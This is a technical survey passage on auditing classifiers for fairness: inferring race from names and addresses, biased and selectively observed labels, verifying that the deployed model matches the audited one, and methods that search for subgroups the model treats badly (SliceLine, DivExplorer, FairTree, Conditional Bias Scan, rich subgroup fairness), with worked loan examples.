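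The auditor can instead count each person in the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of a person of race A and 0.3 of a person of race B, and reverse the weights in the poor one. This gives the correct 40 points, but only because the lender treats the races alike within each neighbourhood. If it favoured race A there as well, weighting would understate the gap. Chen and colleagues inferred race from location alone in about 17 million real mortgage applications. They found that assigning each person to one race overstated the gaps between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. An auditor without recorded race should report both estimates, though the true gap may not lie between them.

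Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured the distortion for car insurance in North Carolina. They matched 1.85 million voters, whose files include self-reported race, to average monthly premiums by postal area, age and sex. They then assigned each voter the most probable racial group based on first name, surname and address.

By reported race, black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' on average. By inferred race, the gap was $3.42, or 29% larger. About a quarter of the voters whom the method labelled black had reported another race, mostly white. Xin and colleagues calculated that this mixing alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71. But the method's errors also varied with the racial and economic make-up of each area, as did premiums, and this more than offset the reduction. After adjusting for age,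 sex and local economic conditions, the gap was still larger by inferred race ($2.27) than by reported race ($1.74).

These premiums were area averages for a standard driver, so race could be related to them only through address, age and sex. Inferring race from addresses may distort findings about other decisions less, or in the opposite direction. Corrections exist but need their own assumptions. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that reduced the error by up to 84% when estimating racial differences in party registration. The method assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded characteristics.

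Inferred race can justify a closer look, but it only weakly supports a precise figure, especially for a small subgroup. Regulators disagree about whether to accept it. American regulators relied on BISG in a case that ended in a $98 million fine for a car-loan company, whereas New York City's rules for auditing hiring tools forbid inferred attributes.

### When the label records the wrong thing

A model that predicts "reoffending" usually learns from arrests, which depend on policing as well as on people's behaviour. A hospital that uses the cost of care as a label for illness has a similar problem.

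Suppose two groups of 100 people each include 40 who reoffend. In each group, a model flags 30 of those 40 and 12 of the other 60, so its actual false positive rate is 20%. In group A, police arrest everyone who reoffends. In group B, they arrest only half, whether or not the model flagged them. The auditor, who sees only arrests, counts the 20 uncaught reoffenders in group B as people who did not reoffend. The model flagged 15 of them, so the false positive rate for group B appears to be 27 out of 80, or 34%.

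Missed crimes can make the less heavily policed group appear to have more false alarms, even when the model treats both groups alike. They can also hide a real gap. If a model wrongly flags more people in a heavily policed group, missed crimes in the other group can make the two false-alarm rates look equal.

Careless labelling can also create an apparent gap in performance between groups. Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, tested speech recognition on urban and rural speakers in India, using transcripts from the kind of annotators that AI firms there typically hire. The software seemed to perform differently for the two groups, but the difference disappeared after rigorous and expensive correction of the transcripts.

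An auditor should find out who creates the label, what event triggers it and whether that process works differently for different groups. If the labels are faulty, collecting more records with the same fault will not help. Where people can check the truth, as with transcripts, the auditor can have a random sample relabelled, but unreported crimes are much harder to find out about.

### When outcomes are known only for some people

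A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if it releases them. This is the selective labels problem, which also arises in hiring, medical testing and policing. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the problem affects error rates but not demographic parity.

In the loan example, the bank approved 300 of 500 younger men and 200 of 500 younger women. Suppose that 90% of those borrowers repaid, and that an auditor now tests a replacement model on them:

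| | Younger men | Younger women |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid an earlier loan | 270 | 180 |
| New model rejects, of these | 27 (10%) | 18 (10%) |
| Refused earlier but would have repaid | 100 | 150 |
| New model rejects, of these | 20 (20%) | 90 (60%) |
| True false negative rate | 47 of 370 (13%) | 108 of 330 (33%) |

The auditor knows only the first two rows and sees equal false negative rates of 10%. The true rates differ by 20 points, because most of the new model's mistakes about women involve women the old model had refused.

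The auditor can still run the new model on everyone the bank refused. Suppose it rejects 60 of the 200 men and 200 of the 300 women. Nobody knows which of these people would have repaid, but the auditor can calculate the lowest and highest possible false negative rates. The men's rate is lowest, at 27 out of 410 (7%), if all the refused men the new model rejects would have defaulted and all those it accepts would have repaid. It is highest, at 87 out of 330 (26%), in the opposite case. For women, the same calculation gives a range from 6% to 57%. The data are therefore compatible with a large gap against women, no gap, or a smaller gap against men.

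Assumptions can narrow these ranges. One common approach is to train another model on the known outcomes to predict the missing ones, but this works only if refused applicants behave like approved applicants with similar records. They may not if, for instance, a loan officer turned people down after an interview that isn't recorded in the data. A lender could also approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, which costs money but provides real outcomes.

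Figures based only on observed outcomes may overstate overall accuracy too, for example if the people whom judges kept in jail would not have reoffended (*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, 2026).

### Keeping the audit tied to the model in use

An audit sample should resemble the people the model is used on. In the loan example, men and women both have a 50% approval rate because each sex is half younger and half older. Suppose the bank starts advertising to students, and 80% of applicants of each sex are now younger. The same model will approve 56% of men and 44% of women. The original audit was correct for the earlier applicants, but its finding that men and women are approved at equal rates no longer holds.

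The threshold for an acceptable gap may not transfer either. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) compares two cities and finds that their benchmarks differ too much for a threshold from one to work in the other. It recommends recalibrating the threshold for each audit.

Findings also may no longer hold once the model changes, and the change can be easy to overlook. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) used a language model to predict from survey records whether people had jobs. They ran it first with precise arithmetic and then in a lower-precision configuration of the kind companies use to save computing. The share of people it selected rose from 45% to 54%. The gap in selection rates between the sexes fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, so the model passed a 5-point limit that it had failed before.

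The change was small compared with the sampling uncertainty, and the model failed again when Zhang and Chu made it select the original number of people, so this result doesn't show that lower precision is fairer. Smaller changes in arithmetic, with the same stored model, altered no verdict under their main tests. Still, an audit report should state which model the owner uses and how they run it.

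An owner can also present data or a model that looks fairer than those in use, so the auditor should draw the sample, preferably at random from the complete log of decisions, and check the log's totals against an independent count. If privacy rules require the owner to remove columns or records, the auditor should know which ones and why.

To check that the deployed model matches the audited one, the auditor can record a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short code that changes if the file changes. The auditor should also record the decision threshold, the software and the numerical settings. The auditor can then submit the same test cases to the live system and compare its outputs with the audited model's.

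Access to internals is more useful here than for measuring a gap. In a separate experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained networks to detect answers that did not come from the case the auditor had submitted. The networks did no better than chance when given only the model's decisions, but improved when also given its scores and internal layers. Owners often refuse this access to protect trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work at the owner's premises or through remote tools that keep the model on the owner's servers, with confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing.

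After deployment, the auditor should resubmit the original test cases to check whether the model has changed, and draw a new sample of recent decisions to check whether the applicant pool has changed. New York City requires a new audit of hiring tools every year, and the EU's AI Act will require a new assessment whenever an owner substantially modifies a high-risk system. A yearly audit can miss changes in a model that is updated every month, so the owner should also have to notify the auditor of each update.

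## Searching for affected groups by listing, pruning and splitting

An auditor who has records of decisions, attributes and outcomes can search them for subgroups that the model treats badly. The simplest approach is to list every rule that describes a subgroup and measure the gap in treatment for each. There are usually too many rules for this, so search programs skip some or split the records step by step instead.

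### Listing rules and skipping small groups

The possible rules form a lattice, a diagram with the whole population at the top, rules with one condition on the level below, rules with two conditions below those, and so on. Lines connect each rule to the rules that add one condition to it. In the loan example, lines run from "women" to "younger women" and "older women".

Adding a condition to a rule can only remove people from the group it covers. If a rule covers too few people, every longer rule built from it does too, and the program can skip them all. Suppose an auditor wants groups of at least 100 applicants and only 80 applicants are disabled. The program drops "disabled" and every combination that includes it. This saves a lot of work, but the audit then can't detect unfair treatment of disabled applicants. In the loan example, a minimum of 600 would leave only the four single-attribute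 groups, and the search would find no gap.

This shortcut doesn't work for the gap itself. In the loan example, women as a whole have no gap but younger women do, so a program can't safely skip a branch just because its broadest rule shows no gap.

Pruning by size comes from frequent itemset mining, a technique for finding products that shoppers often buy together. In 2010, Salvatore Ruggieri and colleagues adapted it to detect discrimination, searching records of past decisions for situations in which members of a protected group did much worse than others.

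*DENOUNCER* (Li, Moskovitch and Jagadish, 2021) applies similar pruning to trained classifiers. In its example, a model predicts whether ten students will pass a Spanish exam and is right about seven. The auditor is looking for groups of at least three students with an accuracy of 55% or less, which means any such group must contain at least two errors. The model makes only one error about the six white students, so the program drops "white" and every rule that includes it. The model is wrong about two of the four Hispanic students, so the program reports "Hispanic".

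The program then adds no further conditions to "Hispanic", because it reports only the most general rules. This keeps the list short but can hide the worst-treated group. In the example, both errors concern Hispanic students in postcode 103, a group of three for whom the model's accuracy is 33%. The model was right about the one Hispanic student who lived elsewhere.

### Stopping early or searching everything

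Slice Finder, a program that Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) presented in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, also stops at general rules. It compares the model's average loss (a penalty for wrong predictions) in a subgroup S with its average loss for the rest of the population, R:

φ = √2 × (L_S − L_R) / √(σ_S² + σ_R²)

L is the average loss and σ² is the variance of the loss. φ is an effect size. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

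The program first divides numerical attributes into ranges. It calculates the effect size for every rule with one condition, then takes those above a chosen threshold and tests them for statistical significance, starting with the largest groups. It reports the rules that pass and adds conditions only to the others. The search ends when it has found as many groups as the user requested or has no rules left to try.

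Suppose all 2,000 applicants in the loan example would have repaid, so every rejection is an error with a loss of 1. No single attribute shows any effect, so Slice Finder moves on to pairs. Younger women and older men each have an effect size of 0.27. Chung and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4 in several of their experiments. At that threshold, Slice Finder would report nothing, even though the bank rejects younger women 13 percentage points more often than everyone else.

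Chung and colleagues also tried Slice Finder on a model that predicts from US census data whether people earn more than $50,000. Its first result was married people, with an effect size of 0.58. This doesn't show that the model disadvantages them. Loss counts errors in both directions, and it can be high simply because a group's outcomes are hard to predict, as in Hedden's coin example. Chung and colleagues treat the model's higher loss for men as a signal of discrimination, but that goes too far for the same reasons. An auditor worried about one kind of error should score only that error.

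Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, objected that stopping early can hide the groups with the largest errors. Their program gives each subgroup a score that rewards a high error rate and penalises small size:

score = α × (e_S / e − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / |S| − 1)

Here e_S is the average error in the subgroup, e the average error overall, |S| the number of people in the subgroup and n the number in the whole dataset. The user chooses α, the weight on error. Only subgroups with scores above zero count.

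In the loan example, younger women make up a quarter of the applicants, and their error rate is 20% higher than average (60% against 50%). With α at 0.95, their score is 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.04, so SliceLine can report them. With α at 0.9, the score falls to −0.12 and SliceLine leaves them out of the results.

SliceLine prunes by error as well as by size. A longer rule cannot cover more errors than a shorter rule it extends. If a group contains 50 errors and the minimum size is 100, no acceptable group within it can have an error rate above 50%. SliceLine uses limits like this to calculate the highest score that any longer rule could reach, and skips the longer rules if that score is too low to make the list. The list therefore contains exactly the highest-scoring rules. On datasets with many closely related attributes, however, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to cap rules at three or four conditions,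 so the guarantee did not cover longer ones.

DivExplorer, which Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis present in *Looking for Trouble*, measures the divergence of every subgroup above a minimum size. Divergence is the subgroup's rate minus the overall rate, and the auditor chooses which rate to compare, such as the false positive rate or the false negative rate. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021) extends divergence to rankings by comparing a subgroup's average rank with the overall average.

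A full list shows how the gap changes with each condition. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, Pastor and colleagues found a false positive rate of 8.8% overall and 15% for black men. A search that stopped there would have missed that the rate was 30.8% for black men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences, but 9.7%, close to the overall rate, for black men with no prior offences.

Full lists are also long and repetitive. DivExplorer can remove a rule if dropping one of its conditions barely changes the divergence. With a limit of five percentage points, Pastor and colleagues cut the list for the census data from 4,534 rules to 40.

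Pastor and colleagues also compared DivExplorer with Slice Finder on invented data with ten two-valued attributes, where the model made errors only if the first three attributes had the same value. DivExplorer ranked the two correct rules first (all three values 0, or all three 1). Slice Finder stopped at six rules that each had only two of the three conditions, and found the full rules only when they raised its effect-size threshold to 1.65.

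In another test, Pastor and colleagues trained a model on altered data so that it would be biased against people over 45 charged with misdemeanours. They asked 35 computer science students to identify the groups most affected by errors. Of the students who saw DivExplorer's results, 89% named at least one of the two conditions, compared with 20% of those who saw only examples of correct and incorrect predictions. Most students who saw Slice Finder's results named only one of the two conditions. This is weak evidence about how the two programs would compare in practice, because each group had only about nine students and Slice Finder ran on its default settings.

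### Comparing each subgroup with its counterpart

DivExplorer compares black men with everybody, but an auditor may want to compare them with other men. Scan statistics, which epidemiologists use to find clusters of disease, can make such comparisons while searching a very large number of subgroups.

Zhang and Neill's Bias Scan looks for the subgroup whose predicted risks differ most significantly from its actual outcomes. Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, developed a version called Conditional Bias Scan, which starts from a protected class, such as women, and searches for the subgroup of women that the model treats most differently from the corresponding men. The biases it finds may be intersectional, as with black women, or contextual, occurring only in some situations, such as when the charge is a felony.

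The auditor first chooses an event, such as rejection among people who would have repaid. The program then estimates how likely that event would be for each woman if the model treated her like a man with the same other attributes. To do so, it fits a model to the men's results, giving more weight to men whose attributes are common among women. It scores each subgroup of women by how far the actual events depart from these estimates:

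F(S) = max over q of Σ [I × log q − log(1 − Î + q × Î)]

The sum runs over the women in subgroup S. For each woman, I is 1 if the event happened to her and 0 if it did not, and Î is the estimated probability of the event. The program chooses the value of q that best fits the data, where q is the factor by which the odds of the event in that subgroup differ from the estimated odds.

In the loan example with everyone able to repay, the bank rejects 40% of younger men, so Î is 0.4 for each younger woman. But the bank rejects 60% of the 500 younger women. Their odds of rejection are 1.5 instead of 0.67, so the best q is 2.25 and the score is 300 × log 2.25 − 500 × log 1.5, or about 40.5. For women as a whole, the excess rejections of younger women and the shortfall for older women cancel, so the best q is 1 and the score is zero. The score also grows with the size of the group, so twice as many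 younger women with the same rates would score about 81.

The program starts with a random subgroup and improves it one attribute at a time. A subgroup can include several values of an attribute, so an attribute with ten values offers 1,023 choices, but a mathematical property of the score lets the program evaluate only ten of them. A single run may settle on a subgroup that isn't the best, so the program repeats the search from many random starting points. It then checks the significance of the best subgroup it found with a test that accounts for the size of the search.

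Boxer and colleagues tested the method on 100 datasets with real attributes from COMPAS but simulated outcomes and predictions. They added bias to a random subgroup of a protected class and measured how closely the detected subgroup matched the biased one. All four versions of the scan did better than GerryFair (the auditing method of Kearns and colleagues) and a similar method, Multiaccuracy Boost. When the bias affected the whole protected class, those two methods could do about as well.

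Boxer and colleagues also gave a subgroup a higher base rate but added no bias and kept its predictions calibrated. The versions that compare error rates still reported this subgroup, while those based on calibration did not. This is the conflict between fairness measures described earlier, which a better search doesn't remove.

On the real COMPAS data, the scan for false positives picked out black men. Among men who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 44% of black men and 19% of others as high risk. Among all defendants who did not reoffend, it rated 42% of black defendants and 20% of others as high risk. The search therefore found a gap only three points wider than a simple comparison by race would have found. Boxer and colleagues counted any score of 5 or more as high risk, which probably explains why these rates are so much higher than DivExplorer's.

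A scan for miscalibration found that men aged 25 or over with up to five prior offences reoffended less often than younger men with similar scores and records. A check by age alone would have missed this, because the scores were calibrated between the two age groups as a whole.

### Splitting the records where errors change

A decision tree searches by dividing the records in two, then dividing each part again. Chung and colleagues tried this in Slice Finder and found two weaknesses. A tree's groups never overlap, so it can find at most one of two overlapping problem groups. Deep trees also end in tiny groups. In the census data, two of the first five groups the tree found had only five and seven people.

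Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, adapted a more careful kind of tree from psychometrics, where researchers check whether test questions are harder for some groups than for others of equal ability. FairTree works with residuals, meaning the prediction minus the outcome for each person. To test for bias by age, it sorts people from youngest to oldest and adds up their residuals in that order, after subtracting the overall average residual from each:

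W(k) = (sum of the first k centred residuals) / (σ × √n)

Here n is the number of people and σ is the standard deviation of the residuals. If errors are unrelated to age, the running total rises and falls by chance and returns to zero at the end. If the model overestimates young people's risk, the total rises as young people are added and then falls. In large samples without any bias, the largest distance from zero exceeds 1.358 only 5% of the time, so FairTree treats larger values as significant.

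Suppose a bank has 400 borrowers, σ is 0.5 and the residuals average zero overall. If the model overstates the default risk of the youngest 100 by 15 percentage points on average, the running total of residuals reaches 15 after those 100 people. Dividing by 0.5 × √400 = 10 gives 1.5, which is significant, so FairTree splits the records at that age. If the same bias affected only the youngest 50, the peak would be about 0.75 and the test would probably not detect it.

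For attributes without a natural order, such as occupation, FairTree uses half of the data to rank the categories by average residual and the other half for the test. When there are several attributes, it splits on the one with the most significant result, after correcting for the number of tests. It then repeats this within each group until it finds nothing significant or the groups become too small.

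FairTree also separates systematic bias from variance. An essay-marking model might give non-native speakers lower marks than they deserve, or it might mark them sometimes too high and sometimes too low. After testing for bias, FairTree subtracts the average residual on each side of any significant split, squares what remains and runs the same test on the squares. A significant result means the errors are more spread out in one group. Debelak suggests that bias may require changes to how the model is trained, while variance often indicates too little good data about a group.

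This distinction is less clear for yes-or-no outcomes. Even a perfectly calibrated model has more variable residuals among people with a 50% risk than among people with a 5% risk (a variance of 0.25 against about 0.05). One group's residuals may therefore vary more than another's simply because its outcomes are harder to predict.

Debelak tested FairTree on simulated essay marks from 1 to 4. With 500 essays and an average difference of 0.2 marks between two groups of equal size, it detected the difference in 93.5% of datasets. An alternative version, which shuffles group membership to see what chance alone would produce, detected it in 9%. When there was no difference, the main version raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of datasets. It was less reliable at detecting differences when the disadvantaged group was small. With a difference of 0.25 marks, it detected the problem 91% of the time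 when that group had 100 of the 500 essays, but 32% of the time when it had 50.

In the same simulations, SliceLine found nothing with α set to 0.6, mainly because of that setting. At 0.6, a group with half the records scores above zero only if its average error is at least two thirds higher than the overall average, and Debelak's differences were much smaller. Sagadeeva and Boehm mostly used 0.95 in their experiments. At 0.9, SliceLine detected some differences but also reported a group in 94% of the datasets with 100 essays and no real difference. Sagadeeva and Boehm had thought such false discoveries unlikely, given manual checks and a large minimum group size. They recommend a minimum of at least 32, whereas Debelak allowed groups as small as ten.

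FairTree can also identify the wrong attribute as the cause of bias. When boys and girls tended to choose different essay topics and the model was biased only against one topic, FairTree always detected a problem but correctly identified the cause in 66% of datasets.

Debelak then tested FairTree on census data, using a model that predicted high incomes with 85.5% accuracy. He added 0.35 to the predictions for everyone under 25 and random noise to the predictions for people who worked more than 55 hours a week. FairTree detected both changes, found a further difference by education and correctly did not flag a randomly shuffled attribute. But it classified both changes as a mixture of bias and variance, while the slower shuffling version classified them correctly. Debelak thinks the large sample of about 9,000 records made even trivial differences statistically significant. An auditor with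 that much data should look at the size of each difference before relying on FairTree's labels.

When Debelak grouped ages into decades, FairTree put the split at 35 instead of 25, because people in their twenties now formed one group. SliceLine, which requires such ranges, missed both added problems and returned the group "male".

FairTree has a more serious weakness in cases like the loan example, where the average error is the same for men and women and for younger and older people. It tests one attribute at a time before making its first split, so unless chance produced a split, it would stop without testing younger women as a group. Its simulations did include a combined effect, but only boys writing on one topic lost marks, so boys as a whole had a lower average, which a test of gender alone could detect. A search of the full lattice doesn't have this problem.

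### Searching without recorded attributes

If protected attributes are missing, an auditor can group similar cases by their other features and see where errors concentrate. Chung and colleagues tried this with k-means, a clustering method that puts each case in the group with the nearest average. The clusters had an average effect size of about zero, so the model did not necessarily make the same errors on similar people. The clusters were also hard to describe, since their members could differ on many features. When a cluster does have many errors, the auditor still has to find out who is in it.

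Images may have no readable attributes. Slice discovery programs such as Domino and PlaneSpot use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then cluster images that have similar numbers and similar errors. Someone then has to look at each cluster and describe what its images have in common.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw the right conclusions from these clusters. They showed 15 people a set of 40 clusters that Domino and PlaneSpot had produced for a model that detects objects in photos, and used random samples of the model's errors as a baseline. Participants described the kind of photo they thought the model handled badly. For each of the 180 descriptions, the researchers collected up to 40 matching photos and checked whether the model did worse on them.

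People were right more often with the clusters than with random errors. But Johnson and colleagues found no significant link between how many photos in a cluster matched a description and whether the description was correct. People also often drew different conclusions from the same cluster. The study was small, so a weak link may exist, but a neat-looking cluster is not enough to show that the model fails on most of a group. Every photo in a cluster might show an older woman whom the model failed to recognise, even if it recognises most older women. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) makes the same point and recommends checking the model on all the examples that fit a description.

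Later tests have mostly measured whether programs can recover groups that researchers already know about. *CB-SLICE* (2026), for example, takes the ten images most typical of a cluster and counts how many belong to the known group. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) used a benchmark with 886 such tasks, on which its own method usually came first, followed by Domino. These tests show which program groups images best, but not whether people would describe the groups correctly. *HiBug2* (2025) adds that the field has no standard evaluation. It also reports that fixing the model's errors in one group can improve its results in overlapping groups, which suggests that some reported groups may share a cause.

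### Choosing a method

| Method | Numerical attributes | Can groups overlap? | Reported time on census data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice Finder | Needs ranges | Yes | Over 100 seconds | Short rules for large groups |
| SliceLine | Needs ranges | Yes | 5.6 seconds, up to three conditions | The highest-scoring rules |
| DivExplorer | Needs ranges | Yes | Under 20 seconds, groups of at least 1% | Every rule above the minimum size |
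| Conditional Bias Scan | Needs ranges | Returns one group | No comparable figure | One rule, sometimes with several values per attribute |
| FairTree | Uses exact values | No | 0.02 seconds, four attributes | A tree showing bias or variance at each split |

The running times come from different computers and tasks, so only large differences between them are informative. Speed rarely matters for an audit with a few protected attributes, but it matters more for very large datasets. SliceLine searched 192 million records in under 45 minutes on a cluster of computers.

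The need for ranges is a smaller drawback than Debelak's results suggest. Pastor and colleagues point out that dividing a range more finely never hides a gap. A group's divergence is an average of its parts' divergences, so at least one part must be at least as far from the overall rate as the whole group. But the finer groups may fall below the minimum size, so an auditor should try several sets of ranges.

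For most audits with a few protected attributes, DivExplorer is the best starting point, because it examines every combination above the minimum size and lets the auditor choose which error to measure. FairTree is a useful second check for age and other numerical attributes, and Conditional Bias Scan suits an auditor who has a particular protected class in mind. If there are too many combinations to list, integer programming can search for the worst one directly.

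## Searching by optimisation, and describing the worst-treated group in rules

When there are too many rules to list, an auditor can write a formula for how badly a model treats a group, then use software to search for the group that maximises it. The answer depends on the formula and on whether the software can prove that no worse group exists, which fast methods usually can't do.

### Weighting a gap by the size of the group

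Kearns and colleagues multiply a group's gap by its share of the population:

violation = P(g) × |P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | g)|

Here g is the group, and the second factor is the difference between its favourable rate and the overall rate. In the loan example, older men are a quarter of the applicants and their approval rate is 10 points below the overall rate, so the violation is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. The auditor sets a limit γ, and the model fails if any group's violation exceeds it. A version for false positives compares false positive rates and counts only members whose true label is negative towards the group's size.

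The weighting stops tiny groups with extreme rates from dominating the search, but it also allows severe unfairness to small groups. A limit of 0.01 allows a 10-point gap for a tenth of the population and a 50-point gap for a fiftieth. It allows any gap at all for a group of 1% or less, so a bank could reject every member of a religious minority that small and still pass.

A group and everyone outside it always have the same violation. The 1,500 applicants who are not older men have an approval rate 3.3 points above average, so their violation is also 0.75 × 0.033 = 0.025. A search for the largest violation may therefore return a favoured group, so the auditor has to check the direction of the gap.

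### Why no fast method always works

The search needs a family of groups to choose from. One option is conjunctions, such as "women and under 30". Another is linear rules, which give each attribute a number of points and include everyone whose total reaches a threshold. Linear rules can express any conjunction. The rule for "women and under 30" gives one point for each condition and requires two. Linear rules can also describe groups that no single conjunction can, such as people who meet at least two of three conditions.

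Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated group in such a family is equivalent to a known problem called weak agnostic learning, in which an algorithm looks for a rule that predicts a yes-or-no label. The problem is "agnostic" because the family may contain no rule that predicts the label perfectly, and "weak" because the algorithm only has to do a little better than guessing. More exactly, if some rule in the family has an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε, the algorithm must find one with an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε′, where ε′ may be smaller than ε.

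To turn an audit into a learning problem, the auditor uses the model's own decisions as the labels and tries to predict them from protected attributes alone. Suppose someone guesses that the bank rejected every older man and approved everyone else. They are right about 300 older men and 800 other applicants, or 55% of the total. When a model approves half of all applicants, as here, the accuracy of such a guess is

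accuracy = 1/2 + 2 × violation

for a group with a below-average approval rate. A group with a large violation therefore gives a rule that predicts the decisions better than chance. The reverse also holds: if a rule predicts the decisions better than chance, the group it describes has a gap. An algorithm that solves either problem can solve the other.

In theory, weak agnostic learning is hard even for conjunctions and linear rules. Under standard assumptions, there are therefore datasets on which no algorithm can find the worst group in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The obstacle is computing time rather than data, since Kearns and colleagues point out that the number of records needed to estimate the rates of all 2^d combinations of d attributes grows only in proportion to d.

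Auditing may be hard in the worst case but not on a particular bank's records. The equivalence also holds for each dataset separately, so if an ordinary learning method predicts the model's decisions well on some dataset, an auditor can use it to audit the model there.

### A shortcut using regression

Kearns and colleagues search for linear groups with linear regression. To audit false positives, they take the people whose true label is negative and fit a regression that predicts the model's decisions from their protected attributes. The suspected group consists of people for whom the regression predicts an unusually high false positive rate. The auditor then computes that group's fairness violation directly.

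This shortcut takes very little time, but it can miss a violation that exists. Any violation it does find is real in the data, so the worst violation must be at least that large. In the loan example, neither sex nor age predicts approval by itself, so a regression on the two attributes gives both a weight of exactly zero. The shortcut therefore finds nothing, although a simple linear rule picks out older men.

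Kearns and colleagues tried the method on Communities and Crime, a dataset about 1,994 American communities. The classifier used 122 features to predict which communities had relatively high rates of violent crime. Eighteen features counted as protected, most of them describing the racial make-up and incomes of residents or the racial make-up of the police. The "individuals" in this audit are whole communities, so a false positive is a lower-crime community that the classifier labels as high-crime.

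They used the audit to train fairer classifiers. One program, the learner, trains a classifier, and a second, the auditor, looks for the group with the largest violation. The learner then retrains with a penalty for unfairness to the groups found so far, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) report that the most accurate classifier had an error rate of 12% and a violation of 0.026, equivalent to a 26-point gap in false positive rates for a group containing a tenth of the communities. Training with the penalties cut the violation to less than 0.005 but raised the error rate to 16%. In the earlier paper, removing all the unfairness the auditor could detect raised the error rate to about 21%, compared with 30% for a classifier that always predicts low crime.

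Since the auditor might have missed a violation, the empirical study also included a check with only two protected attributes, the percentages of white and black residents. This was few enough to compute the violation for each of 400 linear groups on a grid. At the start, the largest violation was 0.028, and communities with many white and few black residents had the higher false positive rates. By the seventh round the bias had reversed, and by the thirteenth it had reversed again. After about 1,300 rounds, no group on the grid had a violation above 0.0028.

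This is good evidence that the method worked for two attributes, but weaker evidence that it worked for eighteen, where a grid would be far too large to check. Both papers also measured unfairness on the same records used for training, so the results may be worse on new data.

The empirical study also tested whether fairness on single attributes is enough to ensure subgroup fairness. On three of four datasets, classifiers trained to have similar false positive rates on each protected attribute still violated subgroup fairness much more than classifiers trained for it. The exception was a dataset about law students.

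### What changes when the data follow a bell curve

Hardness results concern the worst possible datasets, so an audit might be easier on well-behaved ones. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, studied attributes that are independent and each follow a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

They first showed that, among groups of the same size, the violation changes linearly with how accurately group membership predicts the model's decisions. An algorithm that finds the most or least accurate rule of a given size therefore also finds the worst-treated or best-treated group of that size, respectively. The auditor can repeat the search for several sizes.

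Good algorithms of this kind exist for linear rules whose boundary passes through the centre of the data. Hsu and colleagues used one to build an auditing method that comes within any chosen margin of the largest gap. For a fixed margin, its running time is polynomial in the number of attributes, but the exponent grows as the margin shrinks. They describe it as the first method with such a guarantee for a family of subgroups too large to list.

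The guarantee covers only groups that contain exactly half the population, because a boundary through the centre of a bell curve always cuts it in half. Auditors usually worry more about smaller groups. For linear rules with any threshold, Hsu and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a group with even a tiny fraction of the largest violation, or reliably tell whether an unfair group exists. These results assume that the cryptographic problem Learning With Errors is as hard as experts believe.

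The proof uses a classifier that approves people in alternate thin stripes across one hidden direction in the data. An auditor who knew the direction could place a boundary along the edge of a stripe and find a group with a slightly unusual approval rate. To an auditor who doesn't know it, the decisions look random, and telling them apart from truly random decisions would require solving the cryptographic problem.

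*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends the hardness results to groups that contain exactly half the population. The 2024 method still works for a fixed margin. But no polynomial-time method can achieve a margin that shrinks appreciably faster than 1/√(log d) as the number of attributes d grows, so high precision will still require a lot of computation.

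Few audits resemble this setting, since sex, race and religion are categories and don't follow bell curves. Hsu and colleagues suggest that conjunctions, which are more natural for auditors, might allow better guarantees, but leave the question open. Until someone answers it, an auditor whose fast search finds nothing should report that the search found nothing, not that the model is fair.

### An exact search for conjunctions

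Mixed-integer optimisation gives up the promise of speed in return for a provably best answer. In Němeček and colleagues' 2025 paper, it maximises a measure called subgroup discrepancy:

discrepancy = |P(S | approved) − P(S | rejected)|

The discrepancy of a group S is the difference between its share of the approved people and its share of the rejected people. In the loan example, older men are 200 of the 1,000 approved applicants and 300 of the 1,000 rejected ones, so their discrepancy is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. The maximum subgroup discrepancy is the largest discrepancy of any group defined by a conjunction of protected attributes.

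In their 2026 paper, Němeček and colleagues proved that this measure and the weighted violation always pick the same worst group. Let s be the group's share of the population, r its approval rate and a the overall approval rate. The group makes up s × r / a of the approved people and s × (1 − r) / (1 − a) of the rejected ones. Subtracting one from the other gives

discrepancy = s × |r − a| / (a × (1 − a)) = violation / (a × (1 − a))

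The divisor, a × (1 − a), is the same for every group, so it changes the size of the discrepancy but not the order of the groups. The discrepancy is 4 times the violation when a model approves half of all applicants, but about 21 times when it approves 5%. An auditor therefore needs to convert a limit chosen for one measure before applying it to the other.

The 2025 paper also shows how much data the measure needs. With d two-valued attributes and at least N people in both the approved and the rejected group, the true maximum discrepancy exceeds the measured one by at most

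4 × √((2d + log(2/δ)) / (2N))

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The number of possible conjunctions grows exponentially with d, but the formula depends on the logarithm of that number, so the required sample grows only in a straight line. Older measures of the distance between two populations, such as total variation, can need exponentially more data as attributes are added.

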